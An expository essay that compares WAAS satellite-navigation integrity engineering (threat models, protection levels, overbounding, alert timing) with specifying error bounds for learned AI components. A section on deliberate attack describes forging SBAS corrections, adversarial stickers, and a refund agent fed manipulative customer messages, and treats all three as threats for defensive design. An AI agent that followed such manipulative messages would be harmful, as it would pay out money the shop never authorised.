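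Guarantees remain possible for groups that the developer names in advance, but each group needs its own data. The standard method gives a finite range only if the group has at least 1/α − 1 held-out examples, where α is the allowed failure rate. That is 19 examples for a rate of 5% and almost 10 million for a rate of 1 in 10 million. Rare groups also cause problems when the allowed failure rate is much higher. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions about Alzheimer's disease, calibrating separately shrank the range for one rare subgroup to as little as a fifth of its width under pooled calibration, and the range failed to cover that subgroup. Developers can at least estimate how uneven their coverage is, for example with the open-source software released with *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025).

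The impossibility results apply to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. WAAS engineers make many assumptions, for example that the delay in a quiet ionosphere varies smoothly from place to place. Their claim about every approach depends on such assumptions, many of which they record in threat models.

### Threat models

A threat model describes a fault or condition that the system must protect against, including its form, its size and its likelihood. Together the models have to cover everything that could reasonably make an error exceed its bound. Walter and colleagues consider them the panel's most important lesson and the one that the original WAAS design most lacked. The panel's list includes faults that WAAS itself could introduce while GPS is working perfectly. Its main categories have rough counterparts in a learned component, such as a network that estimates distances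 from camera images:

| Threats to WAAS | Possible counterpart for the distance estimator |
|---|---|
| Satellites: clock and orbit errors, distorted signals | A dirty lens, a failing image sensor |
| Ionosphere: disturbances that the stations sample poorly | Scenes that are rare in the training data, such as snow at night |
| Troposphere: small delays in the lower atmosphere | Ordinary haze and image noise |
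| Reference receivers: reflected signals, survey errors | Wrong distances in the training or test data |
| Master stations: estimation and communication errors | Errors in the fitted model, late or lost images |
| Users: errors in the aircraft's own equipment | A camera mounted at the wrong height |

The ionosphere is the most useful of these for comparison because physicists do not fully understand it, so its threat model relies heavily on data. *WAAS and the Ionosphere* (Sparks, Altshuler and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of the model for disturbances that fall between the measurements or lie beyond the edge of the network. The model is a table of the worst estimation errors found in 25 years of data, which WAAS uses to widen its error bounds. WAAS chooses the entry for each point on its grid based on the radius within which it had to search for enough measurements and how lopsidedly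 those measurements lie around the point. The engineers had considered using the radius alone, but some of the worst errors occurred even at small radii, so WAAS would always have had to broadcast wide bounds, which would have reduced availability.

The engineers also simulated cases in which the network observed a storm less well than it actually had, by recalculating the estimates for recorded storms as though some stations had been missing. For a storm in November 2003, they removed the 12 most northeastern stations, which in effect moved a disturbance near the Great Lakes to the edge of coverage, where WAAS could not detect it. That simulation produced one of the most influential entries in the table. In other runs, they deleted the one or two measurements that would have revealed the disturbance most clearly.

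The FAA has updated the model six times since 2003, most recently in May 2023. That update closed a gap exposed on June 1, 2013, when a deep, narrow trough in the ionosphere's electron density formed off the Mexican coast near Acapulco. Only one measurement passed through the trough, and WAAS excluded that measurement because it lay too far south for the estimation method. According to Sparks and colleagues, none of the system's protections dealt adequately with the resulting threat. The engineers raised the minimum ionospheric error bound from 3 m to 6 m in the southernmost band of the grid and to 4.5 m in the next band. The correction came almost ten years after the disturbance, though the FAA still counts no hazardously misleading events since 2000.

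The engineers used to choose days to study by standard indices of geomagnetic activity. They now also consider days when WAAS's own detectors reacted or its coverage dropped. Developers of learned components can make the same mistake if they choose hard test cases by one familiar sign of difficulty, such as rain, and never look at the clear days when the component did badly.

### If nobody knows what makes the component fail

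Engineers can list the ways a satellite clock goes wrong, but no one can do this for a network with millions of fitted parameters, because its errors may depend on unidentified features of the input. A threat model for such a network may therefore cover little more than the failures its developers imagined.

The history of the ionospheric table partly answers this objection. Its makers had no complete theory either, so they collected the worst errors on record, simulated worse ones and kept adding to the table. Developers of a learned component can keep every input on which it failed badly, make harder variants of them, and test each new version on the whole collection. The WAAS engineers likewise rebuilt their table from stored measurements when they changed the estimation method.

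Unlike most learned components, however, the ionospheric table is indexed by two numbers that WAAS can compute at the moment of use, and the bound never shrinks as either number grows. No obvious pair of numbers does the same for a street scene or a customer's email. The 25 years of data also span two of the Sun's 11-year activity cycles, while a year of test drives covers a much smaller part of what can appear on a road.

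Given this objection, we can't claim that the list is complete, so a figure of 1 in 10 million across all conditions isn't credible. A threat model can still help us make a narrower claim. WAAS offers service only within a stated area and withdraws it when it detects a severe storm. Similarly, people writing a specification for a learned component can name the conditions in which its probability holds, specify how the system will recognize them, and treat all other conditions as out of service. They should also reserve part of the permitted risk for failures that nobody listed, and use records from actual use to check whether that reserve is large enough. If a third of the serious failures in a year match no entry on the list, the list is far from complete.

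In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) attempted such a list for the camera systems of automated cars. They started with five weaknesses of neural networks: poor performance in unfamiliar situations, heavy demands on computing power, opacity, implausible outputs such as pedestrians floating in midair, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. They then assessed each weakness using two of the car industry's standard procedures. The safety procedure rates a hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in the situation, and whether the driver could regain control. The security procedure rates an attack by its impact and feasibility. For example, they rated a sticker that makes the network mistake a vehicle for empty road as high in impact, medium in feasibility and high in overall risk. The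 main concerns they identified were unfamiliar situations and sensitivity to small changes.

By the WAAS panel's standard, the result describes the form of each threat but gives no measured size or likelihood. Pavlitska and colleagues state that the ratings reflect their own judgment, not incident data. Some entries are also too general to test. "Failure to detect objects in unseen conditions" covers any unexpected condition, so a test team can't reproduce it. The five weaknesses work better as headings for concrete entries, such as a low sun directly ahead on a wet road.

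### Deliberate attack

The security ratings use feasibility instead of frequency because attacks have no base rate. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often satellite clocks fail, but the number of attacks depends on what attackers want and are able to do, so ten years without an attack do not show that there will be none in the eleventh. Attacks also fail the panel's test for averaging, because an attacker can choose the worst moment and repeat whatever worked. Attackers also look for inputs that a component gets wrong, so a network that errs on 1 in 10 million ordinary images may err on every image that an attacker prepares.

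WAAS's designers included no protection against forged correction messages because they did not see them as a significant threat at the time. Walter, Wang and Blanch (2026) explain in *Limiting the Potential Impact of SBAS Spoofing* that an attacker needs to imitate only one satellite's signal and does not have to overpower the genuine ones. The forged messages can shift the aircraft's calculated position while shrinking the error bounds, so the protection level looks safe. Because the GPS-derived speed stays correct, comparing it with other speed sensors would not expose the attack.

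The current message format allows corrections large enough to cause errors of about 650 m in the distance to a satellite. The designers allowed corrections this large to counter a deliberate degradation of GPS, which the US government has since ended. The attacker can multiply these errors 10 to 50 times by controlling which satellites the receiver uses and how it weights them. The position could then be wrong by as much as 32 km, or 6 km for the dual-frequency service.

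Walter, Wang and Blanch propose two ways to limit the damage until WAAS can authenticate its messages. The simpler one tests the size of the corrections. They counted nine GPS satellite faults from 2008 through 2025 and never two at once, so large corrections to several satellites at the same time are suspicious. The receiver would flag satellite *j* if

|Δ*y*<sub>j</sub> − median(Δ*y*)| > 4.42 × √(σ<sub>GPS</sub>² + σ<sub>WAAS</sub>²)

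Here Δ*y*<sub>j</sub> is the effect of the correction on the measured distance, and subtracting the median removes any clock offset common to all the satellites. The two σ values describe the uncertainty of the GPS signal and of the WAAS correction. For approaches with vertical guidance, the threshold is almost always below 30 m. If two or more satellites exceed the threshold, the receiver would reject that source of corrections. If only one does and its correction is over 30 m, the receiver would drop that satellite.

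False alarms should be rare, since the second-largest WAAS correction stayed below 1.3 on a typical day, compared with a threshold of 4.42 on the same scale. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* (2026), a shorter account by the same research group, suggests that receiver makers could choose a stricter multiplier. Even with this test, a forger could cause position errors of 300 to 1,500 m. The test also does not cover forged ionospheric corrections or forged distance measurements from the WAAS satellites, which could cause arbitrarily large errors.

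The other proposal is to compare the WAAS position with one that the receiver calculates without WAAS. Each position has a protection level, so without an attack the two should not differ by more than the sum of those levels. With today's single-frequency signals, that sum is typically below about 300 m horizontally and 1 km vertically. With dual-frequency signals from GPS and its European counterpart Galileo, the independent position is more certain, and the sum falls below 80 m and 150 m. This check takes more computation, but it also covers the forgeries that the correction test misses.

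Both proposals assume that the GPS signals are genuine, and neither can keep the error in a forged position within the protection level. An error of 80 m is still twice the horizontal alert limit for an approach with vertical guidance, so Walter, Wang and Blanch still want cryptographic authentication, which is several years away.

For a component that handles adversarial inputs, the specification should exclude attacks from the integrity risk and cover them in a separate requirement that assumes an attack is under way. That requirement can limit how much harm the attack does. For example, an agent that issues refunds could be prevented from paying more than the order's value, taken from the shop's own records rather than the customer's message. The developers should also remove permissions that the agent no longer needs, which are leftovers like the oversized correction fields in WAAS. Authentication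 would help less than it does for WAAS, because a genuine customer can send a manipulative message, and a sticker on a road sign has no sender to verify.

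## Bounding the error of each output

A specification that states its operating conditions still needs a way to bound the error of each output under those conditions. One fixed bound would have to cover the worst permitted conditions, so it would be wider than necessary the rest of the time. A WAAS receiver instead keeps recalculating its bound, called the protection level, from the satellites it is using and the error bounds WAAS is currently broadcasting for them.

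### The protection-level formula

For height, the receiver calculates

VPL = 5.33 × √( Σ (*s*<sub>i</sub> × σ<sub>i</sub>)² )

VPL is the vertical protection level, and the sum covers every satellite *i* in use. The error bound σ<sub>i</sub> is a standard deviation, which measures the width of a bell curve (a normal distribution). It describes how far off the corrected distance to satellite *i* might be. It combines the two bounds that WAAS broadcasts, one for the satellite's clock and orbit and one for the ionosphere, with allowances for the lower atmosphere, reflected signals and receiver noise.

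The weight *s*<sub>i</sub> is the change in the calculated height, in meters, when the measured distance to satellite *i* changes by 1 m. A receiver usually has more distances than unknowns, so it finds the position that fits them best, giving less influence to distances with large error bounds. The weights in this calculation form the matrix **S** = (**G**ᵀ**WG**)⁻¹**G**ᵀ**W**, where **G** contains the directions to the satellites and **W** contains 1/σ² for each satellite. The third row of **S** contains the weights for height.

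The product *s*<sub>i</sub> × σ<sub>i</sub> is one satellite's contribution to the uncertainty in height. If the satellites' errors are independent, the standard deviation of the height error is the square root of the sum of the squares of these contributions. Multiplying that standard deviation by 5.33 gives the bound. A normally distributed error has a 1 in 10 million chance of being more than 5.33 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction. ICAO's panel allotted that probability, half of the integrity risk, to errors that occur when everything is working normally.

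For a normal distribution, the multiplier on the standard deviation is 2.58 if the error may exceed the bound 1 time in 100, and 6.11 if it may do so 1 time in a billion. A requirement 10 million times stricter therefore makes the bound only about 2.4 times as wide. This holds only if the real errors are normal far out into the tails.

*A Proposed Integrity Equation for WAAS MOPS* (Walter, Enge and Hansen) derives the formula for the MOPS, the standard for WAAS receivers, and compares it with two alternatives. The safest option adds the contributions without squaring them, which covers the case where every error takes its worst value in the worst direction. In simulations of 10,000 satellite arrangements, that bound was roughly twice as large as the true one, so it would often have made the approach unavailable. The other alternative combines the bounds for individual satellites in a way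 that is valid only for normally distributed errors, and its bound was too small. The chosen formula came close to the true bound without falling below it, but limited computing power meant the simulations could only test probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or higher.

### A fault that the final output hides

Walter and colleagues give an example of a receiver that is using eight satellites. In this table, a satellite's contribution is the size of its weight times its error bound:

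| Satellite | Error bound (m) | Weight, all eight | Contribution (m) | Weight without no. 8 | Contribution (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.595 | 1.39 | 0.451 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 10.10 | 0.258 | 2.61 | 0.437 | 4.41 |
| 6 | 2.32 | 0.162 | 0.38 | 2.005 | 4.65 |
| 8 | 3.74 | 1.000 | 3.74 | – | – |
| 9 | 2.03 | −1.928 | 3.91 | −3.087 | 6.27 |
| 15 | 6.89 | −0.015 | 0.10 | 0.174 | 1.20 |
| 21 | 4.83 | 0.066 | 0.32 | −0.003 | 0.01 |
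| 122 | 6.19 | −0.139 | 0.86 | 0.022 | 0.14 |

The squares of the first set of contributions add up to 39.0, and the square root of that is 6.25 m. Multiplying by 5.33 gives a protection level of 33.3 m, which is below the 50 m alert limit. Adding the contributions without squaring them would have given 71 m and ruled out the approach. The weights add up to zero, apart from rounding, so an error common to all the distances changes the receiver's clock estimate but not the height.

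Satellite 8 is 10 degrees above the horizon, where a hill could easily block it. Without the satellite, the protection level rises to 48.6 m (48.5 m from the rounded values in the table). That is still below 50 m, so the receiver would show the approach as available with or without it.

The weight of satellite 6, however, rises from 0.162 to 2.005. Suppose a fault makes the distance to satellite 6 wrong by 25 m. The height is then off by about 4 m (25 × 0.162) with all eight satellites, but by about 50 m (25 × 2.005) without satellite 8. An engineer who checked only the position from all eight satellites would miss the fault, because an error of 4 m is well within the protection level of 33.3 m. Checking the distance to satellite 6 would reveal it, because 25 m is more than ten times that satellite's error bound.

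Walter and colleagues then looked for other arrangements in which losing satellites changed the weights this much. In 3,724 of 3,726 arrangements, at least one weight changed by more than 40%. For each of those 3,724, they gave the most affected satellite an error just large enough to put the height off by 50 m after the loss. On the triangle chart for the full sets of satellites, every error stayed below its protection level. The chart for the reduced sets showed an obviously unsafe system. The test was pessimistic because each error was on the most sensitive satellite, but the arrangements were random. Walter and colleagues recommend checking both the distances and the positions.

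The same thing can happen in any system that combines several sources. Suppose a vehicle estimates the distance to an obstacle by giving its radar a weight of 0.9 and its camera network a weight of 0.1. If the camera network is wrong by 20 m, the combined estimate is off by only 2 m and might pass its tests. If the radar then fails and the camera network's weight rises to 1, the braking system receives an estimate that is off by the full 20 m. The specification should therefore require a bound on the camera network's own error and tests of every combination of sources that the vehicle may use.

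### Overbounding

The formula can fail if some of its σ values are too small. In one simulation, Walter, Enge and Hansen let the true spread of the errors vary between 50% and 125% of the assumed spread. Most of the assumed values were therefore too large, but the protection level still failed in some arrangements. They concluded that each σ must be an upper limit rather than a best estimate.

Finding an upper limit on the error is difficult because real errors rarely follow a normal distribution into the tails. Walter and colleagues report that the middle of most WAAS error distributions is close to normal, as we would expect for a sum of many small independent errors. Consistency checks make the tails lighter by removing some of the largest errors, but mixing errors from different conditions, some worse than others, makes the tails heavier.

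To illustrate mixing, they simulated 2,900 errors with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 errors with a standard deviation of 2. The mixture has a standard deviation of about 1.05, so an engineer who assumed a normal distribution would set the bound at 5.33 × 1.05, or 5.6. Errors from this mixture exceed 5.6 about 1.7 times in 10,000, which is 1,700 times the permitted rate. For a user in the worse condition, where the standard deviation is 2, the bound would fail about once in 190 uses. The engineer would probably not notice, because a sample of 3,000 errors is more likely than not to contain none above 5.6.

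An overbound is a simple distribution with tails at least as heavy as those of the real errors. In this example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 would work. It gives a bound of 10.7, which holds in both conditions but is nearly twice as wide as necessary most of the time. If the system could recognize the worse condition, it could use the wide bound only then.

Fixed errors of unknown direction also need an overbound. Suppose a measured distance has a bias of size *a*, equally likely to be positive or negative, and random noise with standard deviation σ. Walter, Enge and Hansen propose treating the total error as normally distributed with variance *a*² + σ². When *a* equals σ, the true bound at 1 in 10 million is 6.2σ, and the overbound is 5.33 × √2 × σ, or 7.5σ.

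Noise in the reference stations' measurements prevents WAAS from reliably detecting faults below a certain size, so the bounds need a further margin to cover them. The FAA's *Phase II of the GNSS Evolutionary Architecture Study* (2010) put the historical rate of major GPS faults at about three a year, which is too many to ignore when the allowed risk is 1 in 10 million. According to Walter and colleagues, when nothing is faulty, the bounds that WAAS broadcasts are about three times the spread of the errors. Together with the multiplier of 5.33, this makes the protection level about eight times the 95% error.

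For the ionosphere, WAAS also adds a term for disturbances that its measurements may have missed. *WAAS and the Ionosphere* gives the variance of the bound at each grid point as

σ²<sub>total</sub> = σ²<sub>well sampled</sub> + σ²<sub>undersampled</sub>

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the current estimate, and the second comes from a table of the worst errors on record. For each recorded error, engineers calculate how much variance they would have had to add for 5.33 standard deviations to cover it. For example, if the estimate's own σ was 0.5 m and the actual error was 8 m, the extra term would need a σ of about 1.4 m, because 5.33 × √(0.5² + 1.4²) is about 8 m. WAAS then uses the largest extra term for the current arrangement of measurements, so the bound can be wide even when the ionosphere looks calm.

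Walter, Enge and Hansen also tested the formula on more than a million measurements from four stations of a test network. No vertical error exceeded 4.5 times its calculated standard deviation. At some other stations, errors did exceed the bounds because the receivers had locked on to satellite signals incorrectly, a local fault that WAAS can't cover. A million measurements are too few to confirm a probability of 1 in 10 million. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that no one can know the true distribution at such small probabilities, so a body of experts has to accept the overbound based on a combination of physical knowledge, data and simulation. Developers of most learned components don't have that physical knowledge, so they have to rely much more on data.

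### Predicted variances

The closest counterpart to the broadcast σ is a neural network that predicts its own uncertainty. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find known points, such as the corners of a runway, in images from an approaching aircraft. For each coordinate of each point, the network outputs a position μ and a standard deviation σ. Up to a constant, the training minimizes

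(*y* − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

where *y* is the true position. The first term penalizes errors that are large compared with σ, and the second penalizes a large σ. For an error of a given size, the sum is smallest when σ equals that size, so the network learns to output a larger σ for images on which it tends to make larger errors.

Such predictions are *calibrated* if events with a predicted probability of 90% happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone does not make predictions useful. A forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day is calibrated if that chance matches the yearly average, but the forecast doesn't help anyone choose a dry day. Valentin and colleagues therefore also measure *sharpness* by the size of σ. On a public collection of runway images, they report good calibration and a typical uncertainty of less than a pixel.

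They warn, however, that the predicted uncertainties can be trusted only for images on which the network generalizes well. On unfamiliar images, it may make a severe error and still predict a small σ, because it estimates σ from the same image and training examples as the output itself. WAAS bounds the error of a satellite's signal with measurements from stations at surveyed positions, but a camera in flight has no such reference.

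The error bound also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Valentin and colleagues assume normal errors because many independent causes, such as camera noise and changes in lighting, contribute to them, and their calibration results support this choice. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026) reports heavier tails for networks that locate points on people in everyday photographs. Some of the large errors came from hidden body parts and inconsistent labels. The training method also contributed. Its penalty levels off as an error grows, so slightly reducing a large error hardly changes the penalty, and training does little to correct the worst errors.

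Klushyn and colleagues left the trained network unchanged and added a part that predicts the uncertainty of each point. They then rescaled those predictions using held-out images that represented the intended conditions of use. This approach is convenient for a component that has already passed its tests, because its original outputs stay the same. Student's *t* distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, matched the actual errors better.

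The choice of distribution matters a great deal at small probabilities. For a normal distribution, the bound at 1 in 10 million is about twice as wide as the bound at 1 in 100. For a *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom (a parameter that sets how heavy the tails are), it is 19 times as wide. A few thousand test images can check the 1-in-100 bound, but they contain almost no information about how much wider the 1-in-10-million bound should be. Good calibration at 90% or 99% is therefore weak evidence for a protection level.

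### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction avoids assuming a shape. In the *split* version, developers hold out *n* cases for calibration and rank them by a score, such as the size of the error divided by the predicted σ. For a permitted failure probability α, they take the *k*-th smallest score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

They multiply that score by the new output's own σ to get its bound, so the score corresponds to the 5.33 in the WAAS formula. With 999 calibration cases and a permitted probability of 1%, they would use the 990th score.

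The method breaks down when *k* is greater than *n*, because none of the scores is then large enough and only an infinite bound satisfies the guarantee. A finite bound requires (*n* + 1)(1 − α) ≤ *n*, which simplifies to

*n* ≥ 1/α − 1

A finite bound at α = 1 in 10 million requires at least 9,999,999 calibration cases. A developer with 10,000 cases can get a finite bound only if α is about 1 in 10,000 or higher, however good the model is.

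Even with 9,999,999 cases, *k* would equal *n*, so the largest score would set the bound, and one badly mislabeled image could make every future bound uselessly wide. The guarantee also holds only on average, across easy and hard cases and across all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. Any one set of this size has about a 37% chance of producing a bound whose true failure rate is higher than 1 in 10 million.

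The calibration cases must also resemble the cases in use, which is difficult even when images are easy to collect. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 10 million of them in less than 12 days, but they may show only a few runways in one season's weather. If each 150-second approach counts as one case, as under the rule that ICAO's experts used for WAAS errors, collecting 10 million cases would take 47.5 years of uninterrupted approaches. If the operator then changes the camera or adds an airport with snow on the runway, the old scores may no longer apply. Conformal bounds are practical at probabilities of around 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, where developers can feasibly recalibrate after such changes.

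### Extrapolating from the largest errors

Developers who can't collect 10 million cases could extrapolate from the largest errors they have. Extreme-value theory provides a formula for this. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which errors exceed a high threshold *u* approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. If a share ζ of errors exceeds *u*, the bound for a small probability *p* is

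*u* + (β/ξ) × [(ζ/*p*)^ξ − 1]

Here β is the scale of the excesses and ξ describes the tail's shape. If ξ is negative, the errors have a maximum. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially and the bound becomes *u* + β × ln(ζ/*p*). If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy.

Suppose a distance estimator makes errors above 2 m in 100 of 10,000 independent tests, and the excesses have a scale of 0.5 m. The bound at 1 in 10 million then depends almost entirely on ξ:

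| ξ | Bound at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5.4 m |
| 0 | 7.8 m |
| 0.1 | 12.8 m |
| 0.2 | 24.5 m |
| 0.3 | 53 m |

With only 100 large errors, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. An estimate of 0.1 is therefore compatible with every row of the table, and the developer can't determine from the data whether the right bound is 5 m or 50 m.

Collecting more data would narrow this range, but extrapolation also assumes that the rarest errors have the same causes as more common large errors. Walter and colleagues warn that mixed conditions make tails especially hard to extrapolate. A fault that causes a 100 m error once in a million uses would almost certainly not appear in 10,000 tests, yet it would occur ten times as often as the requirement allows. Extrapolation can therefore show that a proposed bound is too narrow, but not that it is wide enough.

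### Protection levels for learned vision

A few research groups have calculated protection levels for systems that find their position with a camera and a neural network. In *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, Gupta and Gao (2021) tested their method on recorded drives around Karlsruhe, Germany. Their network compares a camera image with the view of a three-dimensional map from an assumed position. It estimates how far that position is from the true one and predicts a variance for this estimate.

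Because Gupta and Gao expected the predicted variance to be too small, they also ran the network from 24 other positions within about a meter of the assumed one. The distances between these positions are known, so each run gives another estimate of the same error. The estimates agree when the network is working well and scatter when it isn't, for example because the scene contains a row of identical windows. Gupta and Gao gave outliers less weight, combined the estimates and their variances into one distribution, and used it to calculate the bounds that the error should exceed only 1% of the time.

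The network was trained on images from 11,455 moments and tested on 4,441 from a different drive, with assumed positions placed at random within 2 m of the true ones. When the bound used only the predicted variance, the error exceeded it about 5% of the time both sideways and along the road, five times the permitted rate. With the full method, the rate was 1% in those two directions and less than 1% vertically. The average gap between the bound and the actual error in normal operation was 0.49 m sideways and 0.77 m along the road.

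These bounds were often too wide to be useful. The sideways alert limit was 0.85 m, and Gupta and Gao list frequent false alarms as a shortcoming. When they set the target probability below 1%, either the failure rate did not fall to match or the bounds grew much wider and false alarms much more frequent. They suspect that their distribution does not describe the errors accurately that far into its tails. The experiment therefore supports a claim at 1 in 100, which is 100,000 times weaker than the WAAS requirement.

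For aircraft landing, Valentin and colleagues borrowed the method GPS receivers use to detect faults by comparing satellite signals. The four corners of a runway give eight image coordinates, but the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the network's predicted corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and measures the difference from the network's output in units of the predicted σ. It rejects the result if the difference is too large. The check usually catches a misplaced corner because it distorts the runway's shape, but an error that moves all four corners in the same way can look like a real turn of the aircraft and go undetected.

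Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, turned this check into a protection level. For each direction of movement or rotation, they calculate

PL = *g* × λ + *k* × σ

The first term covers a fault that the check has missed, and the second covers ordinary noise, as in the WAAS formula. In the first term, the slope *g* is the largest shift in position that a faulty corner can cause per unit of visible disagreement, and λ is the size of disagreement at which the probability of missing a fault equals the maximum permitted. Their product therefore bounds the shift in position from a fault that is hard to detect and points in the worst direction.

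They allowed an integrity risk of 1 in 100,000, split equally between noise and faults. The noise half makes *k* about 4.56. They assumed that each corner is faulty in 1 of 10,000 images, so one of the four is faulty in about 4 of 10,000. To stay within the fault half, the check can miss at most 1 such fault in 80.

In a simulation with a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long and a typical error of one pixel, the protection level from 2 km away was more than 700 m along the approach path and 24 to 52 m sideways and vertically. These bounds were large because moving closer and tilting slightly produce almost the same change in the image when a camera looks straight at a runway. When other instruments supplied the aircraft's orientation, the protection levels fell to under 140 m along the path, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. From 1 km away, using 30 points on the runway instead of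 four reduced the protection level along the path from more than 400 m to less than 26 m, even without a known orientation.

The last figure is below the 40 m horizontal alert limit for a WAAS approach, but it holds for an integrity risk 100 times larger than the FAA's and is based on simulated noise instead of real images. The fault rate is also assumed. GPS has decades of fault records, but Bruvik and colleagues note that nothing similar exists for networks that locate points in images. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 per corner, the check could miss at most 1 fault in 800, and the bounds would have to be wider.

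With four corners, the method can't protect against two faulty corners at once. If faults are independent, two corners fail together in only 6 of 100 million images, which is negligible if the permitted risk is 1 in 100,000 but takes up 60% of it if the limit is 1 in 10 million. Independence is doubtful, though, because a network that mistakes a taxiway's edge for the runway's would probably misplace two corners together. If that happened in 1 of 50,000 images, the risk would be twice even the looser limit of 1 in 100,000.

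Bruvik and colleagues also cite Yang and Pavone, who used conformal prediction to draw a region around each point and then found all the camera positions consistent with those regions. Their method avoids assuming that errors follow a bell curve, but it does not divide the permitted risk among specific faults or compare the result with an alert limit. It also needs as many calibration cases as any other conformal method.

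### A bound for one source and indicators for the other

In VAIPOSA, a project funded by the European Space Agency, only one of two positioning sources has a proper error bound. *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, by Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, describes the system, which positions automated cars with a satellite engine and a camera engine. The satellite engine supplies a horizontal protection level for an integrity risk of 2 in a billion. The camera engine, which has no protection level, tracks the car's movement with two neural networks, one that picks out distinctive points in the images and one that matches them between images.

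A *safety cage*, a layer of conventional software around the AI part, gives each engine a weight between 0 and 1. It cuts off the satellite engine if its protection level stays too large for the width of the road. It cuts off the camera engine if, for example, an image stays frozen for two seconds. Otherwise, the camera engine's weight depends on how many points it finds, how long it takes to find them, and the uncertainty it reports for its movement estimate. The cage compares each of these indicators with its average over the last ten steps, scores the result, and uses the lowest score as the weight.

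Gomez and colleagues chose the averaging periods and cutoffs by trial in simulation, on some of the scenarios they later used for testing. A weight of 0.8 therefore doesn't correspond to any probability of a dangerous error. The indicators are relative to the last two seconds, so a slow decline, such as fog thickening over several minutes, might hardly change the weight.

The cage did improve accuracy. Gomez and colleagues ran 360 simulated drives, each with one fault in a camera or the satellite receiver, and calculated the root-mean-square position error of each drive:

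| Configuration | Median drive | Worst drive |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cage | 4.9 m | 84 m |
| Fixed weights | 6.1 m | 660 m |
| Camera engine alone | 16.2 m | 1,094 m |
| Satellite engine alone | 20.1 m | 3,140 m |

In the cage's worst drive, its position was off by more than 75 m half of the time, compared with 23 m for fixed weights. A passenger would have had no protection level to warn of the error, because Gomez and colleagues leave a bound for the combined position to future work. The satellite engine's bound of 2 in a billion applies only to the satellite position, not to the position the software produces by mixing in the camera's estimate.

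While satellites are in view, the system can still bound the error simply. If the satellite position is within 5 m of the truth and the combined position is 2 m from the satellite position, the combined position is at most 7 m from the truth. The system could add the distance between the two positions to the satellite protection level and compare the sum with the alert limit. This would keep the probability of 2 in a billion without assuming anything about the neural networks. It would not work in a tunnel, where the car most needs the camera, so a specification would have to treat the system as out of service in tunnels or accept a weaker claim there, based on tests of the camera engine alone.

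## Setting the time to alert and the safe fallback

Any error bound will occasionally fail, and WAAS then has 6 seconds to warn a pilot on approach. Six seconds is enough only because the pilot has something safe to do next, so whoever sets a time to alert also has to choose the fallback.

### When the clock starts and stops

The time to alert is counted from when the error becomes dangerous, which can be long after the fault begins. Suppose a GPS satellite's clock drifts by 1 m per minute, as happened in two of the faults since 2008, and each meter of drift moves the calculated height by 1 m. If WAAS does not correct the drift and the protection level is 22 m, the height error takes 22 minutes to exceed it. WAAS then has 6 more seconds to warn the pilot, or 22 minutes and 6 seconds after the fault begins. If the clock jumps suddenly, WAAS may have only 6 seconds in total.

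Under the FAA's 1999 specification, the time to alert starts when the protection level fails to cover the true error for any set of satellites a receiver might be using. In the earlier eight-satellite example, a 25 m fault on satellite 6 shifted the height by only 4 m with satellite 8 in view, but by 50 m without it. The time to alert would start at once, even if every aircraft in the area could still see satellite 8.

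The specification also needs to define when the interval ends. ICAO ends it when the equipment shows the alert, up to 0.8 seconds after the alarm reaches the antenna. The FAA's original limit of 5.2 seconds to the antenna therefore matches ICAO's limit of 6 seconds to the display.

The relaxed figure of 6.2 seconds is harder to interpret. The *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* (2008) allows the ground stations and satellites 6.2 seconds and the receiver another 0.8, for a total of 7. Elsewhere, it gives 6.2 seconds as the limit for the whole system. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots travels 58 m in the 0.8-second difference. A specification can avoid this ambiguity by stating which events start and end the timed interval.

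### Where the six seconds go

Renazé, Bourga and colleagues, in *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, describe how EGNOS, the European counterpart of WAAS, uses its 6 seconds. In the worst case, the steps take this long:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next measurement | 1.0 s |
| Processing at the ground stations and sending data between them | 2.2 s |
| Waiting for the next broadcast | 1.0 s |
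| Broadcasting the message | 1.0 s |
| Receiving, processing and displaying the alert | 0.8 s |

The 2.2 seconds are left after subtracting the other steps, and the central computers take up 0.75 seconds of them. Measuring and broadcasting once a second accounts for half of the budget. WAAS works on the same one-second cycle, and its communication network may add no more than 50 milliseconds.

Faster computers alone would therefore help little. Renazé and colleagues estimate that EGNOS could reach a time to alert of 4 seconds without any change to aircraft receivers if it measured four times a second, sped up its central processing and shortened its communication links. To get close to 2.5 seconds, it would also need a new alert message that takes a quarter of a second to send and carries only an alarm flag for each satellite. The corrections would stay in the ordinary messages.

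If a monitor checks an AI component once an hour, it can take more than an hour to find an error, even if each check takes a millisecond. The monitor can also send an alert before anyone knows what caused the error or what the right answer is.

### Longer limits for other phases of flight

ICAO's *Annex 10*, which contains the international standards for navigation signals, allows more time when an aircraft has more room:

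| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 3.7 to 7.4 km | None | 5 minutes |
| Cruising and flight near an airport, stricter category | 1.85 km | None | 15 seconds |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | None | 10 seconds |
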